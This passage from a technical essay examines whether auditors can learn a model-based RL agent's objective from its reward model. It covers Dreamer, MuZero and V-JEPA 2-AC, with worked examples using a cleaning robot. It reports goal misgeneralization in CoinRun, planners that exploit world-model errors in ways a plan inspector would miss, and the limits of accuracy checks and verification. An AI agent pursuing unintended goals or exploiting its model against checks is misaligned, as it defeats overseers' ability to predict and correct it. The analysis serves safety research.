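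LeCun's claim that such agents are safe by design therefore applies to Mode-2. In Mode-1, a guardrail works only if the policy learned to respect it during training and still does so in new situations, which is the weakness LeCun sees in fine-tuning. He also allows a Mode-1 policy to learn by copying an expert. An auditor could learn nothing about that policy's objective from the cost module, because the module had no role in training it.

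### Policies trained in imagination

The Dreamer agents train their policies on events that a world model predicts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning and notes that Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an earlier agent that planned each time it chose an action. The Dreamer agents therefore use predicted reward to train the policy, whereas PlaNet used it to choose each action.

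DreamerV3 starts from a recorded situation and imagines 16 steps, with its policy choosing the actions. Training then makes each imagined action more or less probable according to the weight

$$\frac{R_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the estimated return, which combines predicted rewards with the critic's values, and $v(s_t)$ is the return the critic predicted from that state. Dividing by $S$, the typical spread of returns, keeps large rewards from outweighing everything else. If the critic predicted 3.5 from a dirty kitchen and an imagined sequence that began with scrubbing returned 4, training makes scrubbing in such kitchens more likely.

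With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, at least 95% of a constant reward's discounted total comes after the imagined steps, so the policy learns mostly from the critic's estimates. Hafner and colleagues also add a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, which encourages exploration. The policy therefore learns from the reward predictor, the critic and the bonus together, and its weights don't record which of them produced a given behavior.

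Developers still use this design. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which concerns the control of agile quadrotor drones, treats DreamerV3 as the representative agent of its kind.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a newer version, Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game during training. It learns in three phases. First, a large transformer learns to predict what happens next in the recordings. The developers then add the current task as an input and train the network to predict the human players' actions and the rewards. Finally, they train the policy in imagined games to earn more of the predicted reward.

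The reward and policy outputs share almost all of their network. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters summarises the situation and the task. From that summary, one small network, called a head, outputs an action, another a reward and a third a value. The last phase of training changes only the policy and value heads, but the second phase trains the whole transformer on human actions and rewards together. In DreamerV2, by contrast, training the policy and critic never affected the world model's representations, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020).

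An auditor of Dreamer 4 can still identify the reward head and test it on any scene. But the reward and policy heads share a summary of the scene. If that summary leaves out an important difference between two scenes, neither head can respond to it, and the reward and the policy would be consistent with each other despite the omission.

The design helps an auditor by preventing the current task from directly influencing the predictions. The part of the network that receives the task can read everything else, but the parts that predict the future can't read that part. Hafner and colleagues did this to keep the world model from confusing the agent's goals with the causes of events. It also meets one premise of the case for inspecting the reward model, which is that the world model should only predict.

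The reward head doesn't contain everything that the policy is trained to do. In the last phase, Dreamer 4 minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-}\ln \pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\ln \pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

$\mathcal D^+$ contains the imagined states where the return was at least as high as the value head predicted, and $\mathcal D^-$ those where it was lower. The first two terms make the policy $\pi$ less likely to repeat the actions taken in $\mathcal D^-$ and more likely to repeat those taken in $\mathcal D^+$. The last term penalises the policy for departing from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy made when the policy had only learned to imitate the human players. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3.

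The policy is thus trained partly to earn reward and partly to act like the people in the recordings, and an auditor who read only the reward head would miss the second aim. The formula also leaves out how much better or worse than expected an outcome was. Training would push a cleaning robot equally hard away from leaving a crumb and from soaking an electrical socket, if both turned out worse than expected. The size of the penalty would still affect the value head's predictions.

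A fixed sequence of prompts gave Dreamer 4 one task after another on the way to finding diamonds, so part of its objective was in that sequence. V-JEPA 2-AC's objective similarly included a schedule of goal images. In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%.

### How MuZero's policy steers its search

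MuZero does plan when it acts, but its policy influences which plans it examines. At each branch of the search tree, it follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average score of the continuations the search has tried so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and $N$ is the number of visits the search has made. Schrittwieser and colleagues use a $c$ that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. An action that the search hasn't tried yet has a $Q$ of 0, so only its probability under the policy can lead the search to try it.

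Suppose the cleaning robot used this search with 50 simulations per decision. Scrubbing the kitchen always scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wiping up a spill beside the socket would score 0.9, but the policy gives it a probability of 0.1 and gives scrubbing 0.9. The search tries scrubbing 39 times before it first tries wiping up the spill, then spends the remaining 11 simulations on the spill because it scores higher. MuZero chooses actions by how often the search tried them, so a robot that sampled in proportion to those counts would still scrub 78% of the time.

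If the policy gave the spill a probability of 0.001 instead, the search would need more than 50,000 simulations to try it once. The reward model might rate the spill correctly, but the robot would never run the model on it. When MuZero generates training data for board games, it adds random noise to these probabilities, so low-probability moves have some chance of being tried.

In MuZero, the policy also replaces some of the rules. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used the rules of the game to exclude illegal moves throughout its search. MuZero uses them to do this only at the first step. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy having learned not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. Beyond the first step, an auditor can therefore no longer read this restriction in code, because the network has learned it.

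He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, cite a theoretical result that describes the policy's influence more exactly. The search distributes its visits approximately as if it were maximizing the score with a penalty for departing from the policy. He and colleagues think this penalty is useful because it keeps the search near actions for which the learned world model is more accurate. For an auditor, it means that MuZero's effective objective includes a preference for the actions its policy already favors, and that this preference is strongest when the search is short.

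Search also influences the policy, because MuZero trains the policy after each search to match the visit counts. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, "search improves training targets, and training improves future search". The policy that guides the current search was therefore largely learned from earlier searches.

### How strong is a policy without search?

If a policy did little more than speed up the search, an agent would play badly without the search. Experiments since 2017, mostly in games, have measured how well agents play without it.

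*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves alone. This 2,130-point gap is very large, since a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. Even without search, the network was about as strong as the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

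Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. A policy network outputs a move directly, while a value network scores the position after each legal move and the agent then plays the move with the best score. The search used 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
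|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead. They had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion scores. Their network predicts the score of each legal move and plays the best one, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with the other programs its rating was 2,299, which was 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect imitation is still out of reach.

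The transformer's only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround. Even if the teacher's ratings had been perfect, the transformer would have missed this rule, because its input left out the earlier positions.

Chess networks that don't search can capture patterns that seem to need long calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela Chess Zero, gives an example in which the team's network picks the only move that holds a draw. The move does so by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break.

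Outside board games, search often matters less when the agent chooses an action. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They set the score of an untrained policy to 0% and that of full MuZero to 100%. An agent that used search throughout training but acted on its policy alone afterwards reached a median of 90.3%. One that used almost no search at any stage reached 46.7%, so search helped mainly by improving the policy during training.

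The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright), where search at the moment of choice helped a great deal. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Their policy did well on Atari without search, and the benefit of search levelled off at about 100 simulations, whereas in Go the benefit kept growing with up to 10 seconds of search per move.

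However, the results vary with the task and the amount of training. He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents on Breakout and two simpler control tasks, and found that the agents scored substantially higher with search than with the policy alone throughout training. Some of that gain may have come from the value function, which only the search uses.

Dreamer 4's 2025 results extend the pattern to a task in which people need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. Its policy acts without search. Training in imagination made the policy more successful and faster than the version that had only imitated people, but imitation had already taught it much of what it could do before any reward affected its actions.

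High scores don't show that a policy shares its planner's objective. A policy can score 90% as many points as its planner by making the same choices most of the time, or by making different choices that happen to work almost as well in the test environments.

### Is reward what the agent is after?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a trained policy need not have reward as its objective. In common training methods, the policy never receives the reward as something to aim for. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy's weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner concludes that developers should ask which computations a reward will reinforce.

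Suppose the cleaning robot's policy receives a reward whenever it cleans a patch of floor. Training strengthens the computation that led to the cleaning, which might be "go to dark marks and scrub them". A robot that learned this may never represent cleanliness or reward, and it may scrub a dark pattern on the tiles for as long as the pattern is there. The reward function would accurately show what the trainers encouraged, but it would be a poor guide to what the robot does.

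PETS is an exception because it calculates each plan's reward and compares the totals, instead of relying on a trained policy's habits. The reward function is therefore part of the explanation for why PETS chose a plan.

V-JEPA 2-AC is also an exception to Turner's argument, because it plans on predicted cost alone. TD-MPC2 is an exception only for the three steps it simulates. After that it relies on a value function trained on reward, so Turner's argument applies to that part of the score. MuZero's search compares predicted rewards, but it also uses a learned value function and is guided by a learned policy. LeCun's agent is an exception in Mode-2 but not in Mode-1.

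The Dreamer agents don't qualify, because they use predicted returns only during training. When DreamerV3 acts, its policy relates to the reward predictor as any other trained policy relates to its reward, so Turner's argument fully applies.

A trained policy might also learn to plan inside its own network, pursuing an objective that isn't held in any separate component. Commenters on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* disagree about whether this is likely. One asks why training would produce a second optimiser in a system already built to be one. Another answers that every module has to optimise something to do its job. A third is moderately optimistic that the world model and the value function will keep doing what their names describe, since engineers can tailor the structure and training of each to its narrow role. This reason for optimism is weaker for a policy,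 whose role is to choose actions that earn reward by whatever computation works.

### Capable policies with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested how a policy can come to pursue something other than its reward. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

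The same thing happened in two other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to open chests when keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were more than they could use, although only opening chests gave a reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal doesn't.

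The reward function in CoinRun was correct, and an auditor would have easily found and understood it, then wrongly predicted that the agent would go for the coin. The agent failed to do so much less often when the coin was placed randomly in even a small share of the training levels, so the fault lay in the original levels, which did not determine which goal the agent would learn.

A policy trained inside a world model faces the same risk. Dreamer's imagined sequences start from recorded situations. If every recording has the coin at the right, the imagined levels will too, and "go right" and "get the coin" will earn the same predicted reward. Even an accurate reward model can't separate the two if its training data never includes a case where they differ.

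Developers with a world model can also use it to simulate levels with the coin elsewhere and train the policy on those. This works only if the world model can predict such levels. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of Dreamer 4's world model on video from all of Minecraft but included the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. The model still learned most of what actions do in the game's two other dimensions, with 76% or 80% of the improvement that a full set of actions brought, depending on the measure. In an earlier trial, they had also left out the video of those dimensions, and the predictions for one of them were poor. Simulation can therefore extend a policy's training beyond the situations in which anyone recorded actions, but the world model must still have been trained on video of similar situations.

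Planning when it acts would also help a CoinRun agent within its planning horizon. The reward model would score a coin anywhere in that range, so the planner could find it. If the horizon were three steps and the coin were on a high platform ten steps away, the agent would depend on its critic. A critic trained on the same levels could have learned that positions further right are better, and would then lead the planner past the coin.

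The actor and the critic can err in different ways, because training compares them only in states that the agent visits. Hamrick and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch in MuZero. They replaced its usual search with one that examined every action without guidance from the policy. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned world model. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, taking the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function makes large errors about actions that the policy rarely takes. So an auditor can't assume that the critic reveals the policy's objective, or the reverse.

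### Comparing the policy with a planner

Supporters of explicit reward models can answer that the reward model is still useful when a policy chooses the actions. It records what the developers trained the policy for, which nobody could reconstruct from the policy's weights. An auditor can also use it as a standard, by running a planner with the world model and reward model in any state and checking whether the policy would have done the same. LeCun's training method already computes this disagreement as the quantity $D$, which the policy is trained to reduce.

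Ruoss and colleagues use two measures that an auditor could also use. The first is the share of positions in which the network picks the same move as Stockfish. The second is how closely the network's ranking of all legal moves matches Stockfish's, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The ranking measure can reveal a policy that makes the right first choice but has a strange second choice, which matters when the first is unavailable.

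A third measure is how much the disagreement costs by the planner's own reckoning:

$$\Delta(s) = \text{score}(a_{\text{planner}}) - \text{score}(a_{\text{policy}})$$

The cleaning robot's planner scores scrubbing the kitchen at 3.52 and driving to the living room at 2.43. When the policy drives to the living room, its choice scores 1.09 lower than the planner's. Counting disagreements alone would give this the same weight as a case where the two choose different but equally good patches of floor.

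Such measurements can find differences between a policy and a planner. On chess puzzles, Leela Chess Zero found the full solution 99.6% of the time with search and 88.6% with its policy alone, so the two must have differed on at least 11% of the puzzles. An auditor could collect those cases and look for a pattern, such as a policy that undervalues sacrifices. DreamerV3 has no planner, but the auditor could build one from its world model, reward predictor and critic.

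When the planner and the policy disagree, either may be wrong. The planner may have found a plan that exploits an error in the world model, and the policy may be right to choose differently. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per decision, far more than in training, their median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. An auditor of those agents who treated the longer search as correct would sometimes have blamed the policy for the planner's mistakes.

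Agreement between the policy and the search is also weak evidence, because the two are rarely independent. MuZero trains its policy on the results of a search that the policy itself guides. The policy and search also use the same value function or network layers, so they can share a mistake, as KataGo's did with the rings. A planner that ignored the policy would be a more independent check, but its answers may be worthless, since Hamrick and colleagues' search collapsed without guidance. An auditor would do better to keep the policy's guidance and add some randomness, or to run the final plans in a trusted simulator if there is one.

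The measurement also covers only the states the auditor tests. On CoinRun's training levels, a planner that sought the coin and a policy that ran right would agree almost perfectly. The auditor would have to move the coin to find the difference, and to think of doing that, would have to suspect that the coin's position matters.

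## How do errors in the world model change what the agent pursues?

An auditor could find that the reward model and the value function are both correct and still fail to predict the agent's next move, because both components score states that the world model has predicted. Suppose the cleaning robot's world model wrongly predicts that the brushes will clean two patches of floor as the robot rolls into the living room. The reward model correctly gives that imagined step a reward of 2, and plan B now scores

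$$0 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 3 = 4.23$$

Plan A still scores 3.52, so the robot leaves the dirty kitchen and receives no reward on the way. Any false reward above about 1.21 at that step would have had the same effect.

The robot plans again once it sees the living room, which limits the damage from one wrong prediction. But if engineers have frozen the world model, it will make the same prediction the next time the robot is in the kitchen. Someone who watched the robot for a week might conclude that it prefers driving to cleaning. Errors that make an action look less useful than it is are harder to notice. If the world model wrongly predicts that scrubbing never removes grease, the robot won't scrub greasy floors, so it won't collect the experience that would correct the prediction.

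### Plans that exploit the model

A planner keeps the plans with the best predicted scores, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the world model overrates it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how the search concentrates on action sequences for which the model's error is favourable, which researchers call model exploitation. An accurate model offers only limited protection because an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where the model is wrong, as Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More*.

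Searching more plans can make the planner more likely to choose one that its model overrates. Suppose the robot's model correctly scores scrubbing at 3.52, but the planner also considers some odd plans that are really worth 1. The model's errors about these plans are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about 0.6% of the odd plans get a predicted score above 3.52. If the planner considers 10 of them, there is a 6% chance that at least one gets a higher predicted score than scrubbing. Considering 500 raises the chance to 95%, with no other change to the robot.

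Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. In their Wall task, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted result is closest to that image, trying 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

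The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In every case the researchers could compare, the failing plan had a better predicted score than the successful plan it had replaced. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was real after 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

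The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the inconsistency by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. The planner's objective, the distance to the goal image, did not change.

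These failures would be hard to catch by checking plans before the agent acts. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. An inspector who decoded that predicted state into a picture would probably have seen the agent at its goal. The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

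This does not affect every planner. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning also helps. In the standard version of the Wall task, each search stops after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and the agent solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

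Search can also be very useful. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a larger search raised the success rate of single plans from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, a task of pushing an object into place. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) set the amount of search separately for 16 combinations of model and task. On average, 30% of the full search was enough, and performance stayed within two percentage points of full planning in 14 of the 16. But the amount ranged from 3.3% to 80%, so an auditor can't assume that results for one agent will hold for another, or for the same agent on a faster processor.

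### Why accuracy is not enough

An auditor might try to rule out these errors by measuring how well the world model predicts. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether better predictions lead to better performance. They trained 1,000 world models for cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running animal. They measured each model's accuracy by the probability it gave to what happened next. They then used PETS to plan with the models and recorded the rewards.

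Lambert and colleagues found that agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs. This relationship didn't hold on data that covered more of the possible states. They call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Engineers train the model to predict well and then use it to earn reward, but accurate predictions don't guarantee high reward.

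They also deliberately altered one cartpole model. An automated search adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while measured accuracy improved slightly. An auditor who compared the two agents would have found the same reward function, the same planner and nearly the same accuracy. Such a harmful combination of small changes may be unlikely to arise by chance, but the mislabelled Wall data show that a model can pass a normal accuracy check and still mislead its planner.

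Later findings are mixed. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, cites studies in which making the world model more accurate improved performance less and less. It also notes that learning from single steps is optimal in theory for an agent that handles its uncertainty in a fully Bayesian way. In 2026, Tech Times reported tests on stable-worldmodel, a platform for evaluating world models, in which the prediction errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily when the testers changed a task's conditions.

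An auditor therefore learns more by measuring the world model's accuracy on the plans that the planner selects. The test by Tian and colleagues does this directly, but it requires a trusted simulator or a real environment where failed plans do no harm.

### Models that keep only what affects the score

Some world models are trained to support planning rather than to describe the world. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Their definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman update, which is the bootstrapping target $r + \gamma v(s')$ averaged over a policy's actions and the model's predicted next states. Here $v$ can be any function that gives each state a number. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set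 of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the bedroom and living room each have a value of 3 for the cleaning robot. Its world model predicts that turning left in the hallway leads to the bedroom, when it really leads to the living room. Driving to either room earns no reward, so the update is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 either way, and the mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice. It does mislead an auditor who reads the predicted states to find out where the robot is going. If the owner later declares the bedroom off limits, the two rooms will have different values and the mistake will affect the robot's choice too.

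Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 400 transition probabilities. One policy and one function give only 10 equations, besides the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Determining all 400 takes 4 independent policies and 10 independent functions. An agent trained for a single task may therefore have a model that works well for that task but is wrong about much else.

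MuZero's world model is of this type because it is trained to predict rewards, values and the policy, not the next image. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's training error also minimises a value-equivalence error. But this result applies to the policy that collected the training data, and an auditor usually wants to know about behaviour the agent hasn't shown yet.

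He and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model can be trusted in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout, for 100,000, 1 million and 500,000 steps respectively. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted reward the sequence really earns with the reward the model predicts:

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

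When the agents followed their usual behaviour, this error was close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily as sequences approached the longest used in training (10 steps in the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout). The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made very inaccurate predictions about the behaviour that the same agents learned later.

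In a further test, He and colleagues ran the search without guidance from the policy and replaced the value function with random simulated play, so that the search depended on the world model alone. With the learned model, it did far worse in Cart Pole than with the true model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Errors in the value function probably caused the collapse that Hamrick and colleagues saw, but they can't explain this failure, because this search didn't use a value function.

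The environments were small and predictable, and He et al. caution that their conclusions may not hold for models with additional training objectives. Still, the results suggest that an auditor can't treat MuZero's world model as a neutral simulator. To find out whether the agent might do something unusual, the auditor would have to run the model on unlikely actions, for which its predicted rewards are least reliable.

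### What the learned state means

MuZero's model predicts reward and value from a learned state, a list of numbers with no labels. If a reward model gives a high weight to the seventeenth number, an auditor can't tell what is being rewarded without knowing what that number represents. The usual ways of testing a reward model, such as changing one feature of a scene and seeing how the score changes, are also harder to apply to imagined states that the auditor can't interpret.

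Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, identify conditions under which a learned state does correspond to the real one. LeJEPA is a method for training the encoder of a joint-embedding architecture, the family that includes V-JEPA 2-AC. If $z$ stands for the true variables of a scene, $z'$ for their values a moment later and $h(z)$ for the encoding, the method amounts to

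$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Successive encodings should be as similar as possible, and the encodings as a whole should follow a standard bell curve in every direction. Without the second requirement, the encoder could give every scene the same encoding.

Klindt and colleagues prove that the best solution is $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, because any bending of the true variables makes successive encodings less similar. For example, if a true variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a quadratic component of the encoding has a correlation of only 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73.

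The proof assumes that the true variables are independent and Gaussian, that their overall distribution doesn't change over time, and that each variable changes by shrinking towards its average and adding independent noise. It also assumes that the encoding has as many numbers as there are variables. A second theorem shows that, in a wider class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. If training comes close to the optimum, the error in recovering the variables is also small.

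Even perfect recovery leaves the auditor with a rotation to undo. Suppose the true variables are dirt and heat, and the encoder has rotated them by 45 degrees:

$$h_1 = \frac{\text{dirt} + \text{heat}}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\qquad h_2 = \frac{\text{dirt} - \text{heat}}{\sqrt 2}$$

A reward model that reads only $h_1$ looks simple but responds equally to dirt and heat. *DSReg* (2026) argues that no condition on the distribution of the encodings could separate such mixtures. An auditor could separate them by measuring the dirt and heat in a sample of scenes and fitting a linear formula. Heat is easy to measure with a thermometer, but a variable like the joy of nearby humans is much harder to measure.

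Klindt and colleagues also prove that an agent planning with the rotated variables finds the same best plan, at the same cost, as one planning with the true variables, provided that rotation doesn't change the cost function. Straight-line distance to a goal meets this condition if the encoder has rotated the goal in the same way. Rotation does change the sum of absolute differences that V-JEPA 2-AC minimises, as well as any term that penalises heat alone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the separate safety terms in LeCun's cost module unless someone first identifies which direction in the encoding represents heat.

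In a test of variable recovery on images of a simulated two-joint arm, a linear formula recovered 95% of the variation when the joint angles came from a Gaussian distribution. When the images came from 10,000 episodes of an agent pursuing goals, the joint angles never explained more than about 50% of the variation in the encoding.

In the setting with the 50% figure, a linear formula could still recover 80% of the variation in one joint angle and 78% in the other from the encoding, so an auditor could tell roughly where the arm was. But half of the variation in the encoding wasn't a linear function of the joint angles, and a reward model that read the encoding could respond to that half as well.

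The goal-directed data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something close to a random walk, but a household robot doing chores wouldn't produce such data. The proof also covers only the encoder. The agent still has to learn how its actions change the encoded state, and the planner can exploit errors in what it learns, regardless of what the encoding represents.

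### Making the agent cautious about its own predictions

Another response to model exploitation is to lower the score of plans about which the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more data to correct their mistakes. They replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

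where $u$ estimates the world model's error for an action and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For the cleaning robot, a penalty of more than 0.79 on the drive into the living room would bring plan B below plan A again, despite the false reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised total never exceeds the total reward the agent would get on average in reality, provided $\lambda$ is large enough and $u$ is never smaller than the true error. No practical method can guarantee the condition on $u$, so their implementation estimates $u$ from the variance that the learned model predicts. If the model is wrong about the living room but predicts little variance there, the penalty may be close to zero and the robot will still go there.

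*MOReL* (2020) uses a strict cut-off instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and any unknown pair leads to a permanent halt with a penalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer penalty may have an advantage, because it lets an agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty for robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulations that enter uncertain regions, which is equivalent to a version of MOReL's halt.

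*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts this pessimism with averaging over all the models that fit the data. If one of four equally plausible models predicts the false reward of 2 and the others predict 0, the average is 0.5 and plan B scores only 2.88.

Pessimism also changes what the agent pursues. Suppose the living room is worth 5, so driving there should score 4.05 and be the best plan. An uncertainty penalty of 1 on the second step lowers this score to 3.15, and the robot keeps scrubbing the kitchen. Its effective objective now includes a preference for the familiar, which an auditor would find in $u$ and $\lambda$ rather than in the original reward model. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. Their penalties therefore cover errors about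 what will happen, but not a learned reward model's errors about how good that outcome would be.

Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on the Wall task, all after 30 rounds of search:

| Repair | Final plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Penalise plans on which five versions of the world model disagree | 61% |
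| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Fine-tune the world model on corrected data | 82% |

The penalty for disagreement is the closest of these to MOPO. It helped, but models trained on the same mislabelled positions can agree on the same mistake. In the round-trip check, a small separate network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. This improved all seven of the planners that had been losing solved problems, five of them significantly. It brought no significant gain to the sound planners, and one's success rate fell from 67% to 52%. Engineers therefore need to measure whether a planner is exploiting its model before they add the check.

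### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious response is to prove that the agent will meet a written specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes this approach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sketches how this might work for a learning agent, but it is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot must eventually deliver a package and always avoid collisions. Software translates these requirements from formal logic into a reward model. While the robot learns, a verifier checks its world model for ways the robot could violate the requirements, and issues a certificate that covers both the requirements and how closely the world model matches reality.

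Such a reward model would do well on the tests of location and understanding, because its meaning comes from a formula that people wrote. Somebody still has to connect the word "collision" to the robot's sensors. Delgrange notes that learning to satisfy formulas is intractable in general for the most common logic of this kind, while some logics that discount the future allow guarantees from a reasonable amount of data.

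The guarantees depend heavily on the world model. According to Delgrange, existing methods that verify an agent during training either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete and differentiable equations for the environment, or don't scale to large problems. Suppose the warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. A verifier that relied on the model would approve the route. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark it as uncertified until the robot has enough data, but this requires a reliable estimate of the model's error in places the robot has rarely visited, which MOPO also needs.

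Small errors can make a guarantee worthless over long periods. The analysis by Yu and colleagues implies that the predicted and real totals can differ by as much as

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 1%, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. Real gaps may be far smaller, but a proof that relied on this limit alone couldn't promise that.

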